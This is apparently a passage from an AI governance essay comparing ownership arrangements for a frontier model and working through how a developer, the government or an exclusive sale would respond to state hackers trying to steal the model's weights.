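| Single government project | Worked against Germany, failed against Soviet spies (E) | Advice only (E) | A price or a contractor's fee (E) | High (A) | Spying and a competing project (E) |
| International project | Many ways in, and members already have access (A) | Very little (A) | Whatever members agree (A) | Low if votes bind; very high if one group captures it (A) | Calmer if they join (A), but they may refuse (E) |
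| Exclusive sale | Best with one isolated copy and none left behind (A) | No limit it can enforce (E) | One price, lower under threat of a taking (A) | High (A) | More spying, perhaps sabotage (A) |

Every entry on concentration of power is based on argument, because no government or company has yet had a system that could replace the people it depends on. Algon has a similar table, which rates open global investment low on concentration and a Manhattan-style project high. Those ratings come partly from Bostrom's opinion and partly from Algon's own judgment, so they don't add independent evidence.

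### An intruder in the network

Suppose a developer finds a hostile state's hackers in its network. They don't seem to have reached the weights, but the developer's security staff think they will within a few weeks.

The developer can take the most urgent steps itself, which are to shut down the system, store an encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection, and limit how much data leaves its buildings. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could send them out in under five hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about six months at one megabit per second. A shutdown gives the developer time to find the intruders, but it can't last forever because it costs revenue and stops research.

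Government help could arrive within days, since the FBI and the NSA can assist a private company without owning any of it. The developer could move the weights to a classified site only if it already had access to one. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its facility clearance. A developer that already runs a model on a government network could move the weights faster, but it would have to check that the intruders' software wasn't copied along with the files.

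There would hardly be time to arrange an exclusive sale. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months over two limits on use without reaching agreement. A sale would also need money from Congress. The intrusion would lower the price too. If it cut the system's value in the earlier bargaining example to $600 billion for the government and $200 billion for the developer, the price would fall from $650 billion to $400 billion. A compelled taking would be quicker. Truman, for example, seized the steel mills before any court could stop him.

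The other arrangements would already have to exist. Algon estimates that open global investment would take months to set up and that the government and international projects would take years. The few available cases fit these estimates. Los Alamos opened about seven months after General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and that was in wartime with almost unlimited priority. CERN took about four years from its first formal proposal. Selling shares also wouldn't remove an intruder. A listed American company normally has to disclose a serious breach within four business days of judging it material, unless the attorney general allows a delay, and the disclosure could warn the hackers that the company had found them.

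Even the fast options depend on the developer asking for help. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about an intruder in 2023, though its executives thought the intruder had no foreign ties. A developer that expected the government to respond by taking its system would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

A standby agreement could reduce that fear. The government would promise to store the encrypted weights at a prepared site for a fixed period, while the developer kept the key and all rights to use the system. They could also agree on how to set the price if the government later bought the system. The two sides would need to sign and rehearse the agreement before any attack, and ideally inform a congressional committee. The government could still break the agreement by forcing the developer to give up the key, but it would have to do so openly enough for the developer to go to court.

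If the hackers have already copied the weights, moving the developer's copy to a vault achieves little. Hospitals, banks and software companies would then urgently need access to the system to find and fix the flaws that the stolen copy could exploit. An exclusive sale would block that access unless the government granted it. The June order's channel for trusted partners would be more useful if the developer and the government had already chosen the partners.
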